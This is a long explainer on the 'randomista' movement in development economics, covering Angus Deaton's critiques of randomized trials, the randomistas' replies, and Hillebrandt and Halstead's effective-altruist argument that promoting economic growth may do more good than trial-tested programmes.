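# Randomistas: Deaton's critique of randomized trials in development and the effective altruist case for growth

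## What is a randomista, and where does the word come from?

A randomista is someone who holds that randomized controlled trials are the main way to learn what works in the economic development of poor countries. Most randomistas are academic economists, but others run charities, foundations or government evaluation offices. Angus Deaton, the Princeton economist who popularized the word, has argued since the mid-2000s that trials deserve no more authority than other kinds of evidence. In January 2020 Hauke Hillebrandt and John Halstead, writing for donors in the effective altruism movement, separately argued that anyone who funds only what trials can test will miss economic growth, which may matter far more.

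Donovan (2018), in *The rise of the randomistas*, found that randomistas are united by agreement about method but differ on policy. They tend to distrust people who claim to know in advance which projects will help. Abhijit Banerjee, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a leader of the movement, stated the working rule in *Boston Review*: where a trial is possible, donors should not spend a lot of money on an intervention until at least one trial of it has succeeded.

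### How a trial works

A randomized controlled trial (RCT) is a study that assigns people or places to a programme by chance and compares them with those not assigned to it. Suppose a charity working in eight villages wants to know whether free fertilizer raises farm incomes. It draws the names of four villages from a hat and hands out fertilizer there. A year later, the typical household earns $540, $560, $610 and $690 in those four villages, and $500, $520, $580 and $600 in the other four. The first group averages $600 and the second $550, so the charity estimates that the fertilizer raised incomes by $50.

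That $50 is an estimate of the average treatment effect. Each village *i* has two possible incomes, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) with fertilizer and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) without it, and the effect on that village is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). The average treatment effect is the mean of those differences over all the villages. Nobody can observe both incomes for the same village in the same year, but the draw from the hat still lets us estimate the mean, because it gives every village the same chance of landing in either group. Averaged over all possible draws, the gap between the two group averages equals the average treatment effect.

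A single draw can still give a misleading result. There are 70 ways to pick four villages out of eight, and if the fertilizer had done nothing, 11 of those draws, or about one in six, would still have shown a gain of $50 or more. This is why real trials usually enrol many more villages, schools or households. But even in a larger trial, the average doesn't show how the effect varied from village to village. An average gain of $50 could mean that every village gained $50, that one in four gained $200 and the rest nothing, or that three in four gained $100 and the rest lost $100.

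Banerjee's favourite example of why researchers should randomize comes from western Kenya. Paul Glewwe, Michael Kremer and two colleagues compared schools that taught science with flip charts to schools that did not. Pupils in the flip-chart schools did significantly better, even after the researchers controlled for every other factor they could measure. But keener parents may have both bought the charts and pushed their children to do their homework. So the team listed 178 schools in alphabetical order, by district, division and name, and gave flip charts to every other school, which Banerjee regarded as effectively random. This time they found no difference between the two groups.

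### The history of the word

Banerjee told that story in an essay called "Making Aid Work", in which he accused aid agencies of lazy thinking and urged them to fund what trials had shown to work. *Boston Review* printed replies, including one from Deaton. He agreed with much of what Banerjee said and expected trials to help build knowledge, though he doubted that results from one place would hold in another. He wrote that it was important to get the matter right because "the arguments of the 'randomistas' are having considerable success", and in the same sentence he warned against another development fad. The ending "-ista" suits that warning because it comes from Spanish, where it marks the follower of a cause, and English often uses it playfully, as in "fashionista".

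Scholars give different dates for this first appearance. De Souza Leão and Eyal (2019), in *The rise of randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in international development*, cite Deaton's use of the word from 2006. *Rebels in Disguise*, a critical article on the movement's Nobel laureates, gives 2007. Both can be right, since the exchange came out in the magazine in 2006 and as a short book the year after. The date sometimes given as 2009 is too late. It is the date of *Should the Randomistas Rule?*, a paper by Martin Ravallion, then the World Bank's research director. Donovan cites Ravallion for the word.

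It is harder to say whether Deaton invented the word. *Rebels in Disguise* credits him with the first use, which is probably correct for print. But he put the word in quotation marks without explaining it, as a writer might do with either his own joke or a nickname already used in economics seminars.

Deaton certainly spread the term. On 9 October 2008 he gave the Keynes Lecture at the British Academy in London. Simons, a blogger who was in the audience, reported the next day that Deaton "poked fun at" the randomistas, by whom he meant Banerjee, Esther Duflo, Kremer and others, while sympathizing with their search for reliable proof of cause and effect. Deaton published the lecture as *Instruments of Development* (2009), whose subtitle includes the phrase "Randomisation in the Tropics".

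Within ten years the people he was teasing had adopted the name. Andrew Leigh, an Australian Labor politician and former economics professor, called his 2018 book *Randomistas: How Radical Researchers Changed Our World*. Its central claim, as Steketee reported in *The randomised route to better government* (2018), is that randomized trials are the best way to establish evidence. Leigh chose the title by experiment. He bought Google advertisements for several candidates and watched which drew the most interest, which cost about $50 and took an hour. When Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer won the Nobel prize in economics in October 2019, the journal *Nature* used "Randomistas" in its headline.

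Some people still hear "randomista" as an insult. After Hillebrandt and Halstead used the word in 2020, a reader called it name-calling and compared it to "Corbynista", a label for supporters of the British politician Jeremy Corbyn. The two replied that they meant it neutrally and that Duflo uses it too. The evidence mostly supports them. *Rebels in Disguise* notes that Deaton meant the word critically, but that it has since become the common term, even among randomistas themselves. Both a hostile article and an admiring book now use it, so the word alone no longer shows which side a writer is on.

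### The movement

The randomistas were not the first to run trials in poor countries. De Souza Leão and Eyal describe an earlier wave, mostly in family planning, public health and education, which began in the 1960s and had died out by the early 1980s. They argue that it ended for political reasons. Governments paid for those trials, the programmes were large and lasted for years, and officials disliked telling citizens that a lottery had excluded them. The second wave relies much more on private foundations and international charities, which don't answer to voters, and its trials are typically smaller and shorter. The two sociologists give the method's technical merits little credit for the second wave's success. That may be too strong, but their comparison explains why much the same method failed to last in one period and flourished in the next.

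The second wave began in the mid-1990s, when Kremer was on holiday in Kenya, where he had taught at a rural school after college. A friend there, Paul Lipeyah, told him that he had to pick seven schools for a charity's new child sponsorship programme. In an interview that Ogden (2026) republished in *Michael Kremer's Approach To Economics*, Kremer recalls suggesting that the charity choose 14 schools and let chance decide which seven got the programme. Until then he had associated randomization with government evaluations costing millions of dollars, but now he thought a researcher and a charity could do it together. Larger trials with the same charity followed. One, in 100 schools over five years, found that new textbooks did not improve results, which shocked Kremer. Another, with Edward Miguel, found that treating whole schools for intestinal worms cut absence substantially.

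Two organizations began organizing such projects on a large scale. Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA) dates from 2002. In 2003 Banerjee, Duflo and Sendhil Mullainathan founded what became the Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL) at MIT, which organizes trials, trains people to run them and presses governments to use the results. Donovan argues that the two organizations met an existing demand. Aid agencies were under pressure to account for their money, and a US congressional commission had found in 2000 that only 5 to 10 per cent of World Bank projects were reviewed within three to five years. The Gates and Hewlett foundations and Britain's aid ministry gave substantial support.

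Growth was fast, though the rate depends on the count used. De Souza Leão and Eyal, drawing on J-PAL's figures from 2018, report that it grew from 4 affiliated professors and 33 projects in 2003 to 161 professors and 902 evaluations in 72 countries by 2017. J-PAL's *By the Numbers* now lists 2,566 evaluations for 2025, across 124 countries, and more than 390 professors. It also lists 103 evaluations for 2003, so it evidently counts differently and the two series aren't directly comparable. The newer series shows a 25-fold increase from 2003 to 2025. IPA's *2025 Annual Report* reports more than 650 randomized evaluations as of June 2026, some of which may overlap with J-PAL's because the two organizations work closely together.

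The 2019 Nobel prize honoured the three economists' "experimental approach to alleviating global poverty". *Rebels in Disguise* points out that the prize was given for a method rather than the theory one might have expected. Deaton had won the same prize in 2015 for his work on consumption, poverty and welfare, so there are Nobel laureates on both sides of the argument over trials.

By 2026 randomistas held some of the senior posts in the field. On 16 September the World Bank (2026) announced that Kremer would become its chief economist from 1 October. Ogden, who has followed the movement for more than a decade, finds this ironic. In the mid-2010s he saw Kremer and his allies as upstarts who challenged a World Bank orthodoxy that put the economy as a whole first, and who favoured measurable projects such as deworming and bed nets. Kremer has now become the Bank's chief economist just as industrial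 and energy policy return to the top of the development agenda.

Leigh, by then an assistant minister in the Australian government, had spoken to officials at the Asian Development Bank in Manila two weeks earlier. In the edited text, *Randomising our way to better policy* (2026), he complained that too many evaluations end with a report and change nothing. He offered a counterexample from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where researchers randomly assigned neighbourhoods of a large city to a progressive or a proportional property tax. The progressive tax raised about 56 per cent more revenue, and the authorities extended it across the city. He said that journals published fewer than 25 randomized trials from developing countries a year in the 1990s, and 274 in 2012. According to a news summary of the speech, *Leigh urges governments to fund only the programmes evidence shows work* (2026),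 he also said that the American Economic Association's register of social science trials lists more than 12,000.

Funding for this work has become less secure. Dean Karlan, who founded IPA, became chief economist of the United States Agency for International Development (USAID) in November 2022 and resigned in February 2025. Edwards (2026) recounts in *Use it or produce it* that Karlan had helped write reforms into the agency's calls for funding, and that those calls were cancelled as the government dismantled the agency. IPA reports that poor countries lost the aid, along with much of the funding for the research that used to guide their programmes.

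### Effective altruism and GiveWell

Effective altruism, a movement that took its name in 2011, consists of donors, researchers and volunteers who use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its followers also support animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes, but global poverty was among their first causes, and many of them follow GiveWell's advice on it. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, former hedge fund employees, founded GiveWell in the United States in 2007. It studies charities in depth, estimates how much good each does per dollar and recommends a small number, including groups that hand out mosquito nets and malaria medicine. Ogden counts GiveWell among the organizations whose existence can be tied to the work of Kremer's generation of upstarts.

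The fertilizer example shows why trials appeal to such donors. If the fertilizer costs $20 a household and raises income by $50, each dollar given produces $2.50 of extra income that year. A donor can work out the same ratio for goats or cash and compare them. Banerjee had done this for schooling in his essay. An extra year of primary school for one child cost $3.25 through deworming, $35 through school meals, about $100 through uniforms in rural Kenya, and about $6,000 through Mexico's Progresa programme, which pays mothers whose children attend school. On those figures, $1,000 buys around 300 extra years of school if spent on deworming and two months if spent through Progresa. Banerjee conceded that the contrast is somewhat unfair to Progresa, since payments to poor mothers do good even if no child's attendance changes. But effective altruists were looking for differences of that size,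 and all four programmes had sounded sensible beforehand.

Donors also seemed unlikely to run out of things to fund. Banerjee and Ruimin He listed narrowly defined programmes that had passed at least one randomized evaluation. Leaving out those that simply transfer income, they estimated that extending the rest to everyone who needed them would cost $11.2 billion a year. Banerjee admitted that the figure involved a lot of guesswork, but it was well above the $6.2 billion a year that the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries had been lending around the turn of the century.

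Such a list can include only what someone can assign at random. Banerjee himself acknowledged that it makes no sense to randomly assign exchange rates or independent central banks to countries, but he treated these as exceptions to a good rule. Hillebrandt and Halstead thought a donor might do the most good through policies of that kind.

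## What did Deaton object to, and how did the randomistas answer?

Deaton objects to the special status of randomized trials, not to their use. He argues that they run into the same problems of inference as other methods in economics, along with a few of their own, so people should judge each study on its details. In *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development* (2010), a revised version of his Keynes Lecture, he granted that a well-run trial can estimate a programme's average treatment effect with very few assumptions. In *Randomization in the tropics revisited* (2019), he called trials useful and noted that he had published papers that use them.

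Few randomistas have answered Deaton point by point. Guido Imbens, an econometrician who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on cause and effect, did so in *Better LATE Than Nothing* (2009). No randomistas agreed to contribute to the book of critical essays for which Deaton wrote his 2019 paper, edited by Bédécarrats, Guérin and Roubaud (2020). The defence in that book came from Ogden's *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution* (2020). Ogden was chairman of GiveWell at the time, so he was not a neutral observer. He thinks that most of the criticisms are valid, but that practitioners have since changed how they work in ways that address many of them.

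### Chance does not guarantee balance

Deaton argues that randomization can leave the two groups in a trial different, though many people believe it makes them alike. He gives the example of four villages, two of which will get a programme. There are six ways to choose the two. If the village elders bid or bribe for the programme, the two keenest villages get it, and anyone can see that the comparison is unfair. A random draw has a one in six chance of picking those same two villages. The comparison would then be just as unfair, but people would be more likely to trust it.

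A larger sample makes such accidents less likely, but one extreme case can still determine the result. In the RAND health experiment, an American trial of health insurance, one participant had a very expensive pregnancy. If each group in a trial has 500 people, a single bill of $1 million raises one group's average cost by $2,000, so the result depends largely on which group the patient was assigned to. Statisticians often drop such cases, but Deaton objects that an insurer would still have to pay the bill.

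Imbens replied that when researchers control who gets a programme, they have little to gain and much to lose by letting people choose for themselves. Deaton's own example supports Imbens, because the elders produce the unfair comparison every time, while the draw produces it one time in six. Deaton's stronger point is that a researcher who knows the villages well can do better than either the elders or the draw by deliberately making the groups alike. In many trials, researchers do some of both, sorting villages into similar sets and then drawing at random within each set.

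### The deworming trial

Deaton also doubted that some of the best-known trials were random at all. His example was Miguel and Kremer's deworming study in Kenya, which he called the movement's flagship. In the study, 75 rural primary schools received treatment in stages. Miguel and Kremer wanted to know whether treating whole schools works better than treating individual children, since children infect one another. They reported that the programme cut absence by at least a quarter.

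Deaton noticed that the researchers had listed the schools alphabetically and assigned them to three groups in rotation, although the paper used the word "random" and its derivatives some sixty times. The flip-chart study in western Kenya had used a similar method.

His first worry was that officials often hand out resources by working down an alphabetical list, so schools near the top may already differ from schools near the bottom. He accepted that this might not have mattered in Kenya, but thought the researchers needed to argue the point, as they would for any study without randomization. His second worry was that the paper's calculations didn't account for how few assignments were possible. If we treat the assignment as a random starting point followed by every third school, there were only three. Even if the medicine had done nothing, the most impressive-looking of the three would have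 come up a third of the time.

Deaton found it entirely plausible that deworming is a good idea and cheap compared with the alternatives. He argued that the study belongs with other careful but imperfect work, and he seems to be right about its method of assignment.

### False discoveries

Deaton does credit randomization with one real advantage. It lets researchers calculate the odds that a result arose by chance, as in the fertilizer example, with its count of 70 possible draws. But he thinks economists often get these odds wrong. He cites Alwyn Young, who reanalyzed published trials and showed that chance alone could explain many of their apparently significant results.

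Economists usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5 per cent of the time. Even when they calculate those odds correctly, readers can easily mistake a significant result for a 95 per cent chance that the programme works. Suppose researchers test 1,000 programmes, of which 200 work, and their trials detect 40 per cent of real effects, a rate known as the trials' power. They will find 80 real successes and 40 false ones, which is 5 per cent of the 800 programmes that do nothing. A third of the successes they announce are therefore false. If bigger samples raised the power to 80 per cent, they would find 160 real successes and still 40 false ones, so the false share would fall to a fifth.

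Lang (2023), in *How Credible is the Credibility Revolution?*, estimated how common such errors are by modelling the test statistics published in leading economics journals. Excluding the very strongest results, 41 per cent of significant results are likely to be false in his preferred model, as are 65 per cent of those that only just reached significance. The usual test divides the estimated effect by its standard error, and a ratio of about 2 counts as significant. Lang calculated that the ratio would have to reach 5.48 before the probability of no effect fell to 5 per cent.

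Those figures cover economics as a whole, so they are not an error rate for development trials. In *(In)Credible Development RCTs* (November 2026), Chai, Lang and Zhong address both false discoveries and low power in such trials, and propose a solution.

*Testing for Underpowered Literatures* (2024) offers some evidence on the other side. It covers 684 articles from top economics journals, of which 145 were RCTs. It estimates that doubling the samples would raise the power of the RCTs by only 7.2 percentage points, compared with 17.3 points for tests that used other methods, and concludes that funders should pay for more trials rather than fewer, larger ones. Blattman (2015) had already argued in *if you run field experiments this might be paper that will make* that if results from one place are a poor guide to another, many rough trials in different places probably teach more than a few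 precise ones.

However, a gain in power of only 7.2 points from doubling the sample is compatible with a large share of false discoveries. If many of the tested programmes have no effect, a larger sample will not help researchers detect one.

Ogden defends trials by comparing them with other methods. He cites a study by Abel Brodeur and colleagues, which found much less evidence in trials than in two of the main alternatives that researchers had manipulated their results to make them statistically significant. He also cites Eva Vivalt, who found that trials exaggerate significance less than other methods do, and less than they used to. Several randomistas helped create the American Economic Association's register, where researchers can record their hypotheses before they see the data.

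Deaton argued unsuccessfully against the association's decision to require registration for trials in its journals. He feared that it would prevent unexpected discoveries. He and Anne Case had not been looking for his own best-known finding of recent years, that death rates had risen among middle-aged white Americans.

The register has so far worked less well than its supporters hoped. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) followed up 5,057 hypotheses from 317 studies that researchers had registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, only 42 per cent of the hypotheses had publicly available results. Of those results, 64 per cent were null, and the team found little evidence that null results were more likely than others to be missing. Contacting researchers directly raised the share of hypotheses with results by only 6.2 percentage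 points.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose a programme raises the monthly income of half the people in a district by $20 and lowers the income of the other half by $10. The average effect is 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = $5, so the programme looks like a success. In another district, the programme has the same effect on each kind of person, but only a quarter of people are the kind who gain, so the average effect is 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −$2.50. If *p* is the share of people who gain, the average effect is 30*p* − 10, so the programme lowers average income wherever fewer than a third of people gain.

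A trial in the first district might not reveal that anyone had lost. Suppose the gainers would have earned $100 without the programme and earn $120 with it, while the losers would have earned $110 and earn $100. Researchers would see that half the comparison group earns $100 and half $110, while half the treated group earns $100 and half $120. They would see the same figures if the programme had left the poorer half at $100 and raised the richer half from $110 to $120, so that nobody lost. Deaton points out that a trial can show a positive average effect even when a programme hurts nearly everyone and greatly enriches a few.

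Researchers can look for such differences by estimating the effect separately for men and women, or for rich and poor. Deaton thinks this is often worth doing, but he warns that anyone who tries enough groups will eventually find a striking result. One large medical trial showed that aspirin helps after a heart attack, but when researchers later searched the data, they found no significant benefit for patients born under Libra or Gemini. Researchers can guard against such results by naming the groups in advance.

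Averages are also harder to interpret when people don't follow the draw. Some refuse a programme they were assigned, and others who were meant to go without it get in anyway. The standard correction gives the average effect only for people whose behaviour followed the draw, which economists call the local average treatment effect, or LATE. Deaton finds the LATE hard to make sense of because policymakers rarely want to know about that particular group. Imbens replies in "Better LATE Than Nothing" that a credible estimate for some people is better than none.

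### Results that do not travel

The two districts above also show why a result found in one place may not hold in another, which economists call the problem of external validity. Deaton insists that this isn't a flaw in the original study, since even a perfect trial can mislead someone who applies its result in the wrong place.

One of Deaton's examples is the arthritis drug Opren. It passed its trials, which included only people aged 18 to 65. But arthritis mostly affects the old, and when doctors gave the drug to older patients, a significant number died of liver and kidney failure. After Mexico's Progresa succeeded in a trial, programs in some thirty countries imitated it. Its payments also depended on visits to clinics, and Deaton observes that paying a mother to take her child to a clinic won't help if there is no clinic.

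Even within the same country, a scheme that works in a trial may not work on a larger scale. Training a few hundred people may raise their wages, but if a government trains a million, wages for that kind of work are likely to fall. Corrupt officials may ignore a project in a few villages but steal from a national one. And the researchers who run a trial are likely to take more care than the civil servants who take over the scheme.

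Deaton therefore wants researchers to ask why a programme worked. If they know the mechanism, they can check whether it is likely to operate elsewhere. If they don't, he thinks even a long run of successes is weak evidence that the programme will work in a new place. If giving people chickens beat giving them money in sixty trials in sixty places, he would still see no reason to expect the same in the sixty-first. That goes too far, because sixty successes in varied places would be good evidence that whatever makes chickens work is common, even if nobody knew what it was.

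The randomistas' first reply is that every method has this problem. Ogden quotes the economist Pam Jakiela, who joked that Deaton and his co-author Nancy Cartwright kept spelling "study" as "R-C-T". Deaton agrees that other methods share the problem, but he complains that people take great care in running trials and much less in deciding where to apply the results.

A better reply is that researchers have tested how well results from one place apply in another. Rachael Meager compared trials of microcredit (small loans to poor people) and found that their results varied less than they had seemed to, so each was a reasonable guide to the others. Hunt Allcott tested how well a trial of energy-saving reminders in one American city predicted their effect in another. Trials did not predict it very well, but they did better than other common methods.

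Researchers have also repeated the same programme in different countries. The best-known example is the graduation approach, which gives very poor people assets, training, cash support and help with saving. Researchers tested it in eight locations. Deaton admitted that its success across countries was surprising, but he doubted that government workers would match the results of highly educated assistants from abroad who wanted the project to succeed. Trials have also become larger. In the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, Karthik Muralidharan and colleagues studied changes to a government welfare programme in an experiment that covered 19 million people. The changes saved an estimated $38.5 million a year.

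The two sides are closer on mechanisms than their rhetoric suggests. Deaton's 2010 paper praised trials that test a theory, including one by Duflo, Kremer and Jonathan Robinson on whether procrastination keeps Kenyan farmers from using fertilizer. Ogden lists many later trials of this kind, including one in Uganda that compared vocational training with subsidies for training on the job. Vocational training raised young people's incomes more, and the researchers could explain that this was because trainees received certificates that other employers recognized, so they could move to better firms.

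Kremer argues that repeated trials can improve a theory even when nobody planned it. In the interview that Ogden republished, Kremer recalls that demand for deworming pills fell sharply when the charity in Kenya began to charge a small fee. In standard theory, health is an investment, so parents should have been willing to pay a little for a large benefit. Later trials of other preventive health products found the same sensitivity to price. Economists revised the theory, and the World Bank, which had long favoured fees for health care, moved away from them. Repeated trials had done what Deaton thought only theory could do, although economists needed theory to recognize the results as a puzzle.

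### Ranking evidence by method

Deaton's broadest objection is to treating randomized trials as a "gold standard". Donors who rank evidence by method will count a small trial that studied the wrong people and lost half its participants, but ignore a large, careful study of the right people because it wasn't randomized. When Deaton discussed some development trials with a senior manager at a large foundation, the manager cheerfully admitted that some of the results were probably wrong, but didn't mind because he or she considered trials more rigorous than any other method.

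A ranking also discourages researchers from finding out why two studies disagree, since they can assume the trial is right. And Deaton thinks it undervalues other ways of learning. Investigators find the cause of a plane crash without a comparison group. Much of the Industrial Revolution came from tinkering, in which people designed each attempt to fix what had gone wrong in the last one.

Imbens defends the ranking of methods that puts trials at the top. Ogden doubts that many randomistas believe in it and quotes Kremer: "I don't think anybody thinks that RCTs are magical". The most cited papers of Banerjee, Duflo and Kremer are not trials. Trials have not taken over the subject either. Only 44 of 454 development papers that 14 journals published in 2015 were RCTs. J-PAL's *Introduction to randomized evaluations* includes advice on when a trial may be the wrong choice.

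This defends the researchers' conduct well, but Deaton also worried about their funders. Under Banerjee's rule that donors should wait for a successful trial, trials rank above other evidence in practice, whatever else he publishes.

### Experiments on poor people

Deaton regards the ethical objections as the most important part of his 2019 paper. Even in the United States, he writes, richer and better-educated people run nearly all the welfare experiments, and poorer people are the subjects. He thinks most of those trials served taxpayers who wanted to spend less on the poor. Poor Americans can at least vote, whereas a villager in Kenya or India has no influence over a foreign donor or professor.

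Deaton asks how people can consent to an experiment when they don't know they are in one, and how freely they can consent when aid money depends on it. He believes some trials on very poor people in India probably could not have taken place in America, even though American ethics boards approved them. He also calls it unethical to burden people with a trial whose sample is too small to answer its question.

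The randomistas usually answer that every new policy is an experiment, and that the only choice is how much to learn from it. This answer is strongest when a charity can't afford to help everyone and would otherwise choose by guesswork, but it doesn't justify a trial that exists only because a researcher wanted to run it. Ogden, who sympathizes with the answer, concedes that practitioners have done less about ethics than about any other criticism. In 2019 a trial that encouraged people in Hong Kong to join anti-authoritarian protests shocked many economists. The argument that followed showed that the profession had no shared principles for deciding which trials are ethically acceptable.

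Some researchers have since proposed practical remedies. *Towards Improved and More Transparent Ethics in Randomised Controlled Trials* describes the problems that arise as researchers plan, carry out and write up a trial, and offers suggestions for each. It notes that many of these problems also affect other research that collects data from people.

### Aid and accountability

Deaton also objects that aid can damage politics in the countries that receive it, a separate objection that would stand even if every trial were perfect. A government that relies on taxes has to keep its taxpayers at least partly satisfied, but one that relies on aid can satisfy donors instead. Where a regime has full control, outsiders can help the poor only when it suits the regime. Deaton argues that aid agencies then give political cover to rulers who persecute their opponents, and that a successful trial can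 give them more. He accuses foundations and effective altruists of treating poverty as an engineering problem and seeing it as a virtue to ignore politics.

He had made the same case in *Boston Review* in 2015, in a reply to Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of effective altruism. As an example, he argued that Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, had won donors' support by improving health care for mothers and children, and that this support helped him maintain an oppressive government. Deaton's advice to students who wanted to help was to go to Washington or London and campaign against the harm rich countries do, for instance through arms sales and unfair trade rules.

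A trial in rural Bangladesh offers a partial answer. In *Does Development Aid Undermine Political Accountability?*, Raymond Guiteras and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak (2015) studied a sanitation programme in about 100 villages. They chose at random which villages got latrine subsidies, then asked people what they thought of their local leaders. Where villagers did not know how the programme had chosen their village, they gave their leader some of the credit. But within villages, households won their subsidies in an open lottery, and the winners thought no better of the leader than the losers did. When the researchers later told some recipients where the money had come from, the undeserved credit disappeared.

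The two economists concluded that aid does not easily undermine accountability. Their evidence suggests that donors can limit the damage by being open about who pays and how they choose. But the evidence concerns local leaders who had no control over the money, whereas Deaton was mainly worried about national rulers who control it. If aid makes a president less answerable to citizens, it does so in every village at once, so researchers could not detect the effect by comparing villages.

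## Why did Hillebrandt and Halstead argue that growth does more good?

Hillebrandt and Halstead argued that the gains from economic growth are so large that even a small chance of achieving them is worth more than a proven programme. They made the case in *Growth and the case against randomista development*, which Hillebrandt posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 January 2020. Much of the reasoning comes from Lant Pritchett, a development economist who had spent many years at the World Bank and was then at Oxford.

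Hillebrandt and Halstead used "randomista development" to mean an approach that investigates and recommends only interventions that RCTs can test. Their main example was GiveWell, which directed $161 million in 2018 to charities backed by trials.

Deaton doubts that trials deserve their special authority. Hillebrandt and Halstead object to what trials leave out, and their objection would hold even if every result the randomistas have published were correct. They thought that many of the most promising policies could not be assigned at random, and listed infrastructure spending, trade liberalization in India, market reforms in China, and state protection of industry in South Korea. These policies don't share a single approach, since India's reforms removed the kind of protection that South Korea had used.

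Hillebrandt and Halstead defined randomista development broadly. They included research on vaccines and Green Revolution crops, because trials can test both, and campaigns to persuade governments to adopt programmes that trials support. Some of this work is hits-based giving, or funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes make up for the rest. They did not claim that growth advocacy is better than these riskier projects. But they pointed out that no trial can test a national campaign, yet few randomistas see that as a reason not to run one, and they asked why donors should then insist on testability elsewhere.

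### Modest claims and bold ones

Hillebrandt and Halstead made three claims that they called "quite weak", in the sense that a reader can accept them without conceding much:

- Prominent economists have plausible arguments that research on and advocacy for growth in low- and middle-income countries (LMICs), the World Bank's grouping of all countries below its high-income line, is more cost-effective than what randomistas fund.
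- Effective altruists have paid too little attention to these arguments.
- Effective altruists who want to help people alive today should make it a priority to find out whether the arguments are sound.

All three could be true even if growth advocacy turned out to be a poor use of money.

The first of their two stronger claims was that improving health is not the best way to increase growth. They cited a review by David Weil, an economist at Brown University, who concluded that better health has only a modest, delayed effect on growth. Health programmes could still be worth funding for the sake of health.

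The other was a prediction that about four person-years of research would find donations to growth work in LMICs that were substantially better than GiveWell's top charities, judged by the welfare of people alive today. They listed some possible grants but did not recommend any. They mostly estimated what economists had achieved in the past, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. Hillebrandt and Halstead acknowledged that this remained to be seen.

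### Income, welfare and poverty

Hillebrandt and Halstead first argued that people in richer countries live much better lives, even by measures that count more than money. Jones and Klenow (2016), in *Beyond GDP?*, combined consumption, leisure, inequality and mortality into a single measure of welfare, which has a correlation of 0.96 with income per head across countries. France's income per head is about 60 per cent of America's, but its welfare is 92 per cent, because the French live longer, work less and have a more equal society. In most poor countries, welfare is even further below America's than income is, because lives are shorter and inequality is extreme.

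Part of this correlation arises because Jones and Klenow's measure includes consumption, which is higher in richer countries. They also stress that welfare and income often diverge widely. Still, no country in their data with less than a quarter of America's income per head had more than a sixth of America's welfare.

Hillebrandt and Halstead accepted that growth does not explain everything. They estimated that 60 years of public health improvements since 1950 had added about eight years to life expectancy at a given level of income. But over the same period, South Korea's income per head rose from about $1,000 to $32,500. Today, people in countries with the higher income live more than 20 years longer than people in countries with the lower one, though income may not account for the whole difference.

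They then argued that the programmes randomistas favour have little to do with why some countries are rich. Denmark did not become richer than Uganda by handing out more bed nets or deworming pills, and nobody credits such programmes with the rise of China, South Korea or Vietnam. Of 4,000 people surveyed in three Indian states about how people escape poverty, only three mentioned help from a charity. Hillebrandt and Halstead conceded that people may prefer to credit their own hard work, or may never notice benefits such as iodized salt.

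Pritchett offered more systematic evidence in his chapter of the book edited by Bédécarrats and colleagues. Using 389 observations of countries in particular years, he predicted poverty rates from median consumption alone, which is the consumption of the person in the middle of the distribution. At poverty lines of $3.20 and $5.50 a day, the median accounted for 98.8 per cent of the variation in poverty rates. He concluded that targeted programmes, together with measurement error and all other factors, could account for at most the remaining 1.2 per cent. Hillebrandt and Halstead repeated that figure. Pritchett's results leave 1.7 per cent unexplained at the lowest line, $1.90 a day, but the difference hardly affects the argument.

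The finding is weaker evidence against targeted programmes than it appears. The median and the poverty rate describe the same distribution, so they must move together to some extent. For example, if the median person lives on the poverty line, half the population must be at or below it. A small programme also cannot explain much of the difference between countries, however much good it does per dollar.

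Pritchett also compared faster growth with better programmes. In a typical country from the poorest quarter of his data, 72.2 per cent of people live on less than $1.90 a day. If the country kept the same median but became one standard deviation better than expected at reducing poverty, the rate would fall to 68.6 per cent. If it instead grew two percentage points faster each year for 20 years, the rate would fall to 35.9 per cent. Even 0.2 points of extra growth would lower it to 67.8 per cent.

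A donor can't simply buy two points of growth, however. Hillebrandt and Halstead recognized that growth might bring huge benefits but that a donor's chance of influencing it might be too small to matter, so they tried to compare the two kinds of spending.

### What a programme returns

Hillebrandt and Halstead chose the graduation approach, which aims to help very poor people, to represent targeted programmes. *A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) reported randomized trials of it in six countries: Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan and Peru. The programme raised incomes in the third year in every country except Honduras, where households were left worse off because the chickens they had received died.

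Hillebrandt and Halstead took the average return across all six countries, about $1.60 per dollar spent, though they used $1.70 in their spreadsheet. These figures are in net present value, which discounts future gains to what they are worth today. At $1.60 per dollar, spending $1 billion in Ethiopia would produce $1.6 billion, or $16 for each of its roughly 100 million people.

The return depends heavily on how long the gains last. Pritchett calculated that in the five successful countries the programme cost an average of $4,545 per household and raised annual household income by $344 in the third year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, $344 a year for ever is worth $344 ÷ 0.05 = $6,880 today, or about one and a half times the cost. If the gains stopped after ten years, they would be worth about $2,660. Pritchett noted that the trial's data do not show that the gains are permanent. When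 he assumed they would shrink as fast as spending on durable goods had fallen between the second and third years, the programme lost money in four of the six countries. If he is right, Hillebrandt and Halstead overestimated the programme's return, which favoured the side they were arguing against.

### What a growth acceleration is worth

A growth acceleration is a lasting upward shift in a country's growth rate. In *Trillions Gained and Lost*, Pritchett, Sen and colleagues (2013) estimated when these shifts happened and valued each acceleration by the extra output it produced compared with business as usual.

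Suppose a country's income per head is $1,000 and its growth rises from 2 to 5 per cent a year. After ten years, income per head is $1,629 instead of $1,219. If we discount each year's extra income at 5 per cent and add up the ten years, the acceleration is worth about $1,440 a head. If it lasts 20 years, it is worth about $5,040, because the income gap keeps widening.

Actual growth accelerations have been worth similar amounts per person, across very large populations. Pritchett put the gains from two accelerations in China, beginning in 1977 and 1991, at more than $14 trillion. He put the gains from two in India, beginning in 1993 and 2002, at $1.1 trillion and $2.5 trillion, and those from one in Vietnam, beginning in 1989, at $455 billion, or about $6,900 per person. He calculated that producing the same gain per person in Vietnam through the graduation approach would cost $333 billion,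 more than the country's annual output.

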